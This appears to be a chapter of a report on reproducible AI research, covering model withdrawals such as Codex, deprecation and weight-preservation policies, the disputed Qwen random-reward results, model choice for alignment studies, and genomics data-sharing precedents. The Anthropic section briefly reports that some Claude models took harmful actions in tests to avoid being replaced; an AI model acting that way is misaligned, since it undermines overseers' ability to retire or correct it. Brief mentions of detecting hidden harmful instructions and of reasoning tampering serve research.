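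## Codex and Qwen: when a company's model is withdrawn or misleads

A researcher who follows all of a company's rules can still lose access if the company retires the model. In March 2023 this happened to everyone who worked with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write computer programs. (OpenAI later gave the same name to its coding agent, a different product.) OpenAI had offered Codex since 2021 as a free, limited beta. On Monday 20 March it announced that access would end that Thursday. It had never published the weights, so researchers could not run the model themselves.

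*OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article from that week, counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. The figure is rough because some of those papers may only have mentioned the model, and other papers that relied on it may have named it only in the main text.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon gave way and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," he wrote. A spokesperson pointed out that Codex had always been a free beta with tight usage limits. That is a reasonable answer to a disappointed customer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check a published result. Researchers had to apply for continued access, OpenAI decided who qualified, and the access was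 for a limited period that OpenAI didn't specify. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for the main Codex model, so the extension probably lasted about nine months.

### Why a newer model is not a substitute

OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement for Codex. Suppose a paper had reported that a certain wording of requests raised Codex's success rate from 45% to 60%, and another group then got 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with or without that wording. The original result may have been a fluke, or the wording may make no difference to the newer model. Only tests on Codex could show which. If the wording did help GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be a new finding about that model, and the original paper's figures for Codex would still be unchecked.

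Two versions of a model with the same name can behave very differently. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether numbers are prime. OpenAI updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores changed by as much as 60%. The paper also notes that companies may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a memory of past conversations to a commercial chatbot, and a change to any of these can alter its replies even if the model stays the same.

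Some kinds of research remain valid after a model is withdrawn. If a study only needs to show that some model can do something, one well-documented case is enough. If a closed model finds a mathematical proof, anyone can still check the proof once the model is unavailable. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are adequate for these purposes, adequate only in principle for measuring or comparing models, and inadequate for studying models' internals.

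Research on open models also uses closed ones. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, warns about the growing use of closed models as judges, which score the replies of the model under study. If a judge is withdrawn, researchers can't score new methods on the same scale. Conversation data has a similar weakness. WildChat's logs are still public, but OpenAI scheduled the last listed versions of the models that wrote the replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to shut down by 23 October 2026. After a shutdown, researchers can't ask the models follow-up questions. OpenAI had earlier recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo as the replacement for Codex.

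### Longer notice, with exceptions

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from its API, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. These rules don't cover the ChatGPT app. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the app when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after complaints. OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final removal from the app about two weeks in advance, and left the API unchanged.

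| Model | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| First versions of GPT-5 and o3 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |

Anthropic promises less for its API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models.

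Six months is long enough to finish an experiment, but replication usually starts after publication. The first version of GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and will have been available for 16 months when it is withdrawn. A student who began a project with it at launch, worked for a year and then waited several months for peer review could publish at about the time the model became unavailable.

OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning of its models. Organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuned models from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Safety researchers whose experiments depend on fine-tuning will soon need a special arrangement to run them on OpenAI's closed models.

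### Anthropic keeps the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: retiring models restricts research on them, some users are attached to particular models, models may have interests of their own, and some Claude models took harmful actions in tests to avoid being replaced.

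Keeping the promise costs little, because even a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits on one ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes expensive hardware. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, because each needs its own machines even if few people use it.

Preservation makes later access by outsiders possible but does not guarantee it. Anthropic did not promise to let anyone run the stored models or examine their internals, and its commitment does not cover what would happen to the files if the company failed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the policy as going beyond anything at other labs but wanted a practical way to keep some access to old models.

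Anthropic has so far kept one model available after retiring it. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and on the API for people who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API access liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers are fond of it, and made no commitment to do the same for later models. A researcher whose paper relied on a less popular Claude model can't count on having access after it is retired.

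### Meta's Llama and the limits of a downloaded copy

Open weights protect researchers from this kind of loss. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open release was the best course for both Meta and the world. A year later he wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. But people can keep using the copies of Llama they already have. The National Deep Inference Fabric can go on serving the 405-billion-parameter version, and Fudan University's dictionaries will still work with the 8-billion-parameter one.

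Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows it, because the maker may update or remove the public files. They also recommend publishing the code and hardware details, since both can affect the output.

If a company stops publishing weights, outsiders can't study the internals of its new models. They can still study the old ones, but they gradually learn less from them about the models in use. Google and Alibaba made most of the models on Neuronpedia, so a policy change at either company would affect much of the field.

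### Qwen improves on random rewards

Alibaba's popular open Qwen models remain available, but research that relied on them may have been misleading. In 2025 many researchers were trying to improve models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, and most of the work used Qwen. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that some of the apparent progress might have little to do with the methods being tested. Several members of the group worked at Ai2, which makes the Olmo models.

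In this kind of training, a model writes a group of replies to a mathematics question, and a program gives each reply a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four replies is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct reply gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

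Now suppose a coin toss decides each reward. A wrong reply is then as likely as a right one to get a positive advantage, and the average advantage of any reply is zero, so the model should learn nothing useful.

Shao and colleagues tried this and several other rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

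| Reward | A reply earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | It matches that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin lands on heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

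Random rewards therefore gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The group then repeated the experiment on eight more models. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, including the reward for wrong answers. Llama and Olmo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was informative. The Olmo models gained significantly only from rewards for correct answers.

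The group also retested two published methods that need little or no labelled data. Both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families, so anyone who had tested only on Qwen could have credited the methods with results that depended on the model.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out a habit Qwen already had. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. These answers were right more often than those in plain language. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share that used Python to 95.6%. Making the model begin with the words "Let's solve this using Python" produced part of the gain without any training, raising its score by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

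They pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, to explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habit. A typical limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be. The rule therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random updates in both directions can end up favouring what the model already tends to do.

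### Had Qwen seen the test?

The original study's results on AIME 2025 suggested another explanation. That competition's problems were newer than the models' training data, and on them the rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed Qwen's score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a group centred on Fudan University, looked for signs that Qwen had memorised MATH-500. The group gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often they gave the correct answer from the partial problem.

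| Model | Test | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench was too new for Qwen to have seen. The contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included many MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions. This contamination, as researchers call it, could have been unintentional, because such problems are common on public websites.

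The Fudan group then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random and wrong rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The comparison is imperfect because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and the group gave partial credit for close answers. The group also found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, had lowered the Qwen base model's starting score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template.

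Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. They took activations from a Qwen model trained on misleading rewards, copied them into the original Qwen one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. The effect stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They found no comparable pattern in Llama. They could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers of Qwen. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same signs of memorisation, while Olmo 2 did not.

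Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This may overcount memorisation, because the model may have got some of those questions right by learning to format its answers better.

### Why the explanation is still in dispute

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable improvement without clipping, though they noted that such runs varied a lot by chance.

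Chen's group thinks the strength of the model matters more. They measure the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct replies should have received but didn't. If n of the G replies in a group are correct, then

expected damage = n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16 replies with 8 correct, the expected damage is 4. With 14 correct, it is 14 × 2 / 16 = 1.75, so a strong model should be more stable. The formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 replies are correct, so separating the two cases takes a further argument, which shows that when most replies are correct, more of the damage comes from failing to reward right answers and less from rewarding wrong ones.

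Chen and colleagues also report that random rewards raised a Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training without clipping later collapsed. They conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. But this Llama model was trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, and they acknowledge that both Llama and R1 show contamination on the same test. They also used QwQ-32B to show that the effect extends beyond Qwen-Math, but both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team.

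Better evidence came from Olmo, because its intermediate checkpoints are public. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of Olmo 2 using newly generated arithmetic problems. One came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. They trained both on identical replies with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had written the replies, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6.

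Since the replies and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. The results also varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. A researcher who reported a single lucky run could therefore mislead readers.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A later Olmo checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, it never scored above 23%. Mao and colleagues suggest that training can help a model use abilities it already has, even when neither the question nor the reward contains any information about the right answer.

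The contrast between Qwen and Olmo is therefore less clear than it first seemed. The released Olmo 2 gained little from random rewards on MATH-500, but some of its checkpoints can gain a lot on easier problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, because Qwen could complete many of the problems from memory, but it can't explain gains on problems created after the model was trained.

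### Choosing models for an alignment experiment

Alignment researchers face the same risk. Suppose someone trains a Qwen model with a new reward for honesty, and its score on a well-known honesty test rises. The model may have become more honest, or it may have memorised the test, or almost any training may bring out a careful style that the test happens to favour. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from an experiment on one model family.

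The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment on several model families, but models with different names can belong to the same family. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of how models respond when someone tampers with their written reasoning, covers five "families/lines". Three of them are Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5-Math, so the study really covers three families, Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral. The effect appeared in all three, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Qwen alone. Models from different companies can also share a flaw if they were trained on the same websites or on each other's outputs.

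For this reason, at least one of the models should have public training data. Olmo's is public, so a researcher can search it for the test questions instead of inferring contamination from the model's behaviour. If an effect appears in Olmo and the questions aren't in its data, memorisation of those questions is an unlikely cause.

Testing across model families can also show how widely a method works. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a way to tell answers written under secretly harmful instructions from answers written without them. On answers by an Olmo model, the method had an AUROC of 0.94 when an Olmo base model scored them and 0.82 when a Qwen base model did. The two base models did about equally well on Qwen's answers. Testing with Olmo alone would have made the method look more reliable than it is when the scorer and the model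 being tested come from different families.

Training a control on an uninformative signal takes fewer resources than repeating the experiment on a second model family. In the honesty example, the researcher would train another copy of the model with random rewards and see if its score rises too. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses both safeguards. It tests a training method on seven models from four families, and on Qwen it also tests a version with the useful content removed from the training signal. That version produced no gain, which makes the gains from the full method more credible.

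Researchers sometimes choose a model because free dictionaries are available for it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, examined the internals of a Qwen3.5 base model because the dictionaries it needed existed only for base models. It acknowledges that nobody deploys that model, and reports an anomaly in the chat version that the base version doesn't share. AxBench tested only Gemma 2 for a similar reason, and its results might differ on another model family.

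Studying more model families takes more computing, which is a burden for someone with four GPUs. A result from one family can still be useful if the researcher makes clear that it covers only that family. If a widely used model deceives people, that matters whether or not Llama does the same.

### Which remedies would help

Pinned versions are the easiest improvement. OpenAI already gives many models a dated name, so researchers can specify which version to use. Michaelov and colleagues say that a provider would also have to commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and credibly assure researchers that those versions had not changed. They know of no provider that does all this. A complete record would also include the hidden instructions and filters around the model.

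A longer minimum notice period would prevent another withdrawal like Codex's, and companies could offer it at modest cost. But it mainly helps people in the middle of an experiment. Six months' notice doesn't help someone who doubts the resulting paper three years later, when the model is gone.

Companies could help that reader most by leaving the weights of retired models with a neutral host. The host would load a model when an approved researcher asked for it, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with its largest models. Ten retired models could then share one set of machines, so the cost would not rise in proportion to the number of models. The deposit could also outlast the company, whereas Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does.

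The obstacles are the risks of theft, misuse and exposed trade secrets. These risks should shrink as a model ages, but not to zero, since a retired model may share much of its design with its successor and thieves could strip its safeguards. A company that won't trust an outside host could run the same service itself. Anthropic does something close to this with Opus 3, but only for that one model and without access to its internals.

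Legal protection would let independent testers study closed models without risking the accounts they need for the rest of their work, though it would not bring back a retired model. A company would promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts, even if they broke its ordinary terms of use. The Fudan group's memory test, for example, gets a model to reproduce its training text, and the provider of a closed model could treat such requests as an attack. A voluntary promise would be weaker than a law, because the company could withdraw it as quickly as OpenAI withdrew Codex.

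As a precaution, researchers can save and publish every prompt and reply, with the date and the model's exact name, without needing anyone's permission. Others could then recheck the scoring and statistics after the model is withdrawn, though they couldn't try new prompts.

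## Genomics: how companies and public projects shared the cost of common data

A single company, nonprofit or public funder paid for most of the artifacts described so far. In genomics, governments, charities and competing drug companies have several times shared the cost of data that anyone could use. Economists have also measured how research changed when an owner restricted access to such materials, which nobody has yet done as carefully for AI.

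A human genome is a sequence of about three billion units of DNA, each written as one of the letters A, C, G or T. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of these letters. Some stretches are genes, which cells use to make proteins. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% the same, so it differs at about three million positions. A single position where people's letters differ is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. Researchers look for links between genes and traits, such as the link between the HTT gene and Huntington's disease, because a link can lead to a diagnostic test or a drug. Many companies therefore use lists of genes and SNPs to develop the products they sell.

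### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990. Its main funders were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy in the United States, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, in Britain. In UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler says that in biomedical research at the time, "a successful investigator held onto their own data as long as they could". Holding onto data would not work for a genome that laboratories around the world were sequencing in pieces.

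The American funders first asked for release within six months. In February 1996, the leading laboratories and funders met in Bermuda and agreed to much faster release. Their statement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, puts all human sequence from large publicly funded centres in the public domain. Some centres would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters each day. In April 1997, NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, gave its large sequencing grantees 24 hours to release stretches of 2,000 letters or more (NHGRI, 2003). Grantees who ignored the policy could expect it to count against them in later funding reviews.

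Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust recalls in *The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium* (2003) that two scientists, John Sulston and Bob Waterston, had to talk the other research leaders into fast data release. The funders did not impose it. One reason for it, given in the Bermuda statement, was to stop the centres themselves from gaining a privileged position. Fast release also made patents harder to get, because an invention that is already public counts as prior art and nobody can patent it afterwards. Eisenberg (2000) points out in *Genomics in the public domain* that a 24-hour deadline left grantees little time to file patent applications of their own.

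In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, which planned to sequence the whole human genome within three years. According to Morgan, Venter told NIH to leave the human genome to Celera and work on the mouse. The Wellcome Trust responded by approving a plan to double its funding for human sequencing in Britain, and the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

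Celera was a private company, but it allowed some free use of its data. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) describes the terms. Anyone could view the data for free, and academics could use it in non-commercial research and publish the results, but nobody could redistribute it. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they paid because, Venter said, they "didn't want to wait for it."

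Publishing its data put the public project at a disadvantage to Celera, which could add the public sequences to its own and so always had at least as much data. Eisenberg notes that this may also have strengthened Celera's patent applications, since a company with half a gene's sequence could download the other half and apply for a patent on the whole gene.

### Merck pays a university

In September 1994, four years before Celera existed, the drug company Merck announced that it would fund Washington University in St. Louis to sequence fragments of human genes and put them in public databases. Merck kept no rights to the results. It gave the cost only as "several million" dollars. Outsiders' guesses went up to $10 million, which the trade newspaper BioWorld reported was more than any American genome centre received in a year.

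Merck was late to the field. Its competitor SmithKline Beecham had agreed to pay up to $125 million for rights to genes that Human Genome Sciences discovered, and Pfizer subscribed to a private database run by Incyte. An Incyte vice president told BioWorld that Merck was "a little scared" and wanted to act as a spoiler. Merck's own explanation, which is compatible with the vice president's, was that anything that advanced basic biomedical research was good for Merck.

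By spring 1996 the university had submitted more than 245,000 fragments, which covered 65% of the human genes then known (Human Genome News' *Merck Gene Index Update* (1996)). The total had passed 800,000 by 1998. The number of patents this prevented is less clear. Eisenberg thought the project was unlikely to stop patents on complete genes, but Robert Merges, a law professor at Berkeley, says in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (2004) that it helped ease the threat from patents on fragments.

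### The SNP Consortium

By the late 1990s, drug companies wanted a map of SNPs to help identify people prone to a disease or likely to respond to a drug. Each large company would need one, and Glaxo estimated that a first map of 150,000 SNPs would cost about $250 million. A French firm, Genset, had reportedly begun filing patent applications on SNPs.

In April 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up a nonprofit to make one map for everybody. IBM and Motorola, which wanted to put SNPs on chips, joined too. The original budget, in a consortium memo published by NIH (1999), was simple:

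10 companies × $3 million + $14 million from the Wellcome Trust = $44 million

The consortium commissioned academic groups to find and map the SNPs. Morgan reports that it mapped 1.25 million, which works out to about $35 each, compared with almost $1,700 each under Glaxo's plan. Sharing can't explain the whole difference, because Glaxo's figure was only an estimate and the public genome probably made the mapping much easier. The total is uncertain, since Morgan also mentions "close to 1.5 million" and Merges says 1.8 million were posted. But with any of these totals, a company that contributed $3 million paid far less per SNP than it would have under Glaxo's plan.

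Members received the data at the same time as everyone else, partly because competitors who share data only among themselves risk breaking American antitrust law.

The consortium did not follow the 24-hour rule, however, because a newly found SNP is of little use until researchers know its location in the genome, and publishing it early might help somebody else to patent it. Instead, the consortium filed patent applications that it never meant to turn into patents. Under American law, it could convert each application into a "statutory invention registration", which gives its owner no power to exclude anyone but counts as prior art from the day of filing. The consortium could then map the SNPs in private and publish them each quarter. Eisenberg observes that, as a result, scientists who needed an SNP in the meantime had to go to a private collection.

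The International HapMap Project followed. It charted which variants people tend to inherit together, and it too released data before publishing its own analysis.

### UK Biobank sells a head start

UK Biobank stores samples and health information from half a million volunteers. Companies have paid to sequence the volunteers' exomes, the parts of the genome that code for proteins. Regeneron and GSK started with 50,000 people. In 2018 a consortium of eight companies, including Regeneron, AstraZeneca and Pfizer, began sequencing the other 450,000 at Regeneron's laboratory.

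In return for their money, these companies could use each batch of data alone for what UK Biobank calls "a brief exclusivity period" before it went into the common database. The finished collection covers over 470,000 people. Only approved researchers can use it, on a cloud platform, so it is not in the public domain (UK Biobank's *Final data release from the world’s largest whole exome sequencing project*).

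The head start caused some friction. During their exclusive period, AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer built a public website of results from the first 300,000 exomes and posted a paper about it, so outsiders could read the findings before they could get the data to check them. According to UK Biobank's *Availability of exome sequence data*, the companies then temporarily withdrew the paper at UK Biobank's request, although its results were still valid.

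| | Who paid | Who produced the data | Release rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Governments, Wellcome Trust | Publicly funded centres | Within about a day | Complete sequence in 2003 |
| Merck Gene Index | Merck | Washington University | Public, no rights kept | Over 800,000 gene fragments by 1998 |
| SNP Consortium | Companies, Wellcome Trust | Academic groups under contract | Quarterly, to everyone at once | At least 1.25 million mapped SNPs |
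| UK Biobank exomes | Companies | Regeneron | Payers first, then approved researchers | Over 470,000 exomes |

### Why rivals paid for data anyone could use

Drug companies call such work pre-competitive because they cooperate on it and compete on what comes after. Merck expected to make its money on drugs rather than gene sequences, and it needed university scientists to do much of the basic research that leads to new drugs. Eisenberg argues that free data helps such a company because it lets academics do the early work with public funds.

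The companies also feared that somebody else would own the data. If fifty firms each held a patent on a different fragment of a gene, anyone developing a drug would have to find and bargain with all fifty. Legal scholars call this an anticommons. To avoid it, a company can pay to make something public so that nobody can own it, which Merges calls a "property-preempting investment." Merges quotes Richard Epstein, who concluded that gene fragments were worth far more to their owners for blocking others than for use.

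This still leaves the problem of free riders. A drug company could have stayed out of the SNP Consortium, saved $3 million and used the same map on the same day. Suppose it expected to lose $100 million if a competitor came to own the SNPs. Paying was worthwhile if its contribution raised the chance of a public map by more than

$3 million ÷ $100 million = 3 percentage points

Because only ten companies took part, each could reasonably believe that the project might fail if it withdrew. The Wellcome Trust's $14 million, almost a third of the budget, made it less likely that the other members' money would be wasted. Members also had a say in the work plan. They wanted data good enough for drug regulators, and some hoped that regulators would more readily accept a genetic test if outside scientists could check the markers it relied on.

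Companies that are behind have the most to gain from making data and tools public. Eisenberg noticed that it was often "the laggards rather than the leaders" in sequencing who praised the public domain. Both Merck and the SNP Consortium started after private competitors did. Merges sees the same pattern in software. IBM invested heavily in Linux, a free operating system, partly to weaken Microsoft's Windows. Linux's open-source licence reassured customers that IBM could not take control of it later. A similar motive may explain some open-weight AI models, whose makers have usually been behind the developers of the leading closed models.

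### What Celera's restrictions did to research

Williams compared how scientists used genes that Celera had sequenced first with how they used genes that were public from the start. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were subject to Celera's terms for one or two years before the public project sequenced them again. For each gene, Williams counted the papers linking it to a trait and checked whether a diagnostic test used it by 2009.

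| Genes first sequenced in 2001 | Average papers, 2001 to 2009 | Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's | 1.2 | 3.0% |
| Public | 2.1 | 5.4% |

This gap could be misleading because the public project targeted some medically important genes early, which may have left Celera with less interesting ones. Papers published before 2001 suggest that it did. Adjusting for those papers reduced the gap to 20 to 30 percent, but scientists might have known things about the genes that didn't appear in them.

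Williams therefore followed the same genes over time:

papers on gene g in year y = gene effect + year effect + β × held + error

The variable "held" is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 once it is public. The gene effect accounts for anything permanent about the gene, including how interesting it is, and the year effect for changes that affect all genes, such as a rise in research funding. The remaining effect, β, was −0.11 papers a year, or about 45% of the average. Papers increased in the first public year and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had merely delayed publishing until the restrictions ended, papers would have surged and then declined.

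The last test compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which genes came first, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but the genes released later were still less likely to have a known link to a trait in 2008. The extra year seems to have delayed knowledge of these genes by about a year, and scientists did not make up the delay. This is the cleanest comparison but also the least precise, and the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the years.

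Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had attracted as much work as the public ones. Some of the missing effort probably went into other genes, so science as a whole lost less. Many observers think Celera's arrival sped up the public project, so the results don't show that Celera did harm overall. Williams suggests that a government could have had both the faster sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

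Surprisingly, even these mild restrictions had a measurable effect. Academics could use the data for free, and everyone knew the terms would expire. But a researcher who hoped to develop a test would have had to negotiate with Celera, which was also applying for patents, and nobody could predict the outcome of those applications.

### Mice that became easier to get

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied genetically engineered mice, which scientists use to investigate cancer and other diseases. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making them, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required annual reports on the research, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories, and gave DuPont a share of any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 NIH persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academics. Scientists could then fill in a short form to get the mice from the Jackson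 Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds and distributes them.

Two other kinds of mice, which did not become easier to get in those years, served as a control group. The University of Utah held a patent on Knock-out mice but never enforced it, and Spontaneous mice had natural mutations. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so Murray and colleagues tracked citations to 2,171 such articles, 130 of them on DuPont's mice.

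Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose yearly citations to the Knock-out articles fall from 200 to 150 as the articles age, while those to the Cre-lox articles fall from 40 to 39. The Cre-lox articles kept 97.5% of their citations and the others 75%, so the estimated effect is

0.975 ÷ 0.75 = 1.3, an increase of 30%

The method allows for Knock-out mice having been more popular to begin with, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the agreements. Murray and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' earlier trends, and they argue that scientists could not have predicted the timing of the agreements.

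The actual estimate was also 30%, with 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43% later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The new work also covered new subjects. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), papers citing the articles on DuPont's mice began to use more keywords that had not appeared in earlier citing papers, while those citing the Knock-out articles used fewer.

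The published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the number of new mice, which is some evidence against a company's possible objection that nobody will invent them without the prospect of charging for them. But academics, who work for reputation and grants more than for licence fees, made many of these mice. We can therefore infer little from the finding about whether DuPont would have developed Cre-lox without a patent.

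### Who publishes first

Scientists build careers on papers, but rapid release lets anyone publish the first analysis of data that others produced. In December 2000 NHGRI began requiring producers to release raw sequence every week, long before they could assemble it into a genome. In return, it let them bar others from publishing the first whole-genome analysis, though any other use of the data was allowed. By early 2002 scientists were arguing over whether such limits belonged in a public database.

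In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 data producers, users, journal editors and others to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to settle how the data should be shared. The Trust's report on the meeting, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), gives duties to producers, users and funders. Producers should release all their data immediately and without conditions, and publish a description of the project at the start that users can cite. Users should cite it and respect the producers' wish to publish the first major analysis. Funders should make release a condition of the grant and pay for the databases, their upkeep and the producers' own analysis.

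The producers gave up an enforceable rule in exchange for funding and an expectation that users would be courteous. The agreement has no penalty for a user who publishes first, which the report accepts as "a necessary risk". A large centre with secure funding can bear that risk more easily than a student with one dataset. The agreement partly reflects this difference by covering only "community resource projects", which exist mainly to supply data to others. Scientists whose data is a by-product of their own research can decide for themselves whether to release it early.

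### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Everyone who sequences human DNA is studying nearly the same genome, and a good sequence stays useful for decades. There are many AI models, however, and they are soon replaced. Google DeepMind needed a second suite of dictionaries less than 17 months after the first. A consortium that spent two years on one model might finish after researchers had moved on to others.

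The public project ended Celera's control by sequencing the same genes again, which it could do because nobody owned the human genome. Outsiders cannot recreate Claude or Gemini in the same way, however much public money they have, because companies own those models.

Engineered mice are a closer match because people made them, companies could own the methods, and scientists had many strains to choose from. A fully open model such as Pythia resembles a standard strain that any laboratory can order. According to Cook-Deegan (2017), the Human Genome Project's practice of sharing came from researchers who worked on a common animal, the nematode worm. Alignment researchers could similarly agree to concentrate on a few open models, although a mouse strain stays useful longer than a language model.

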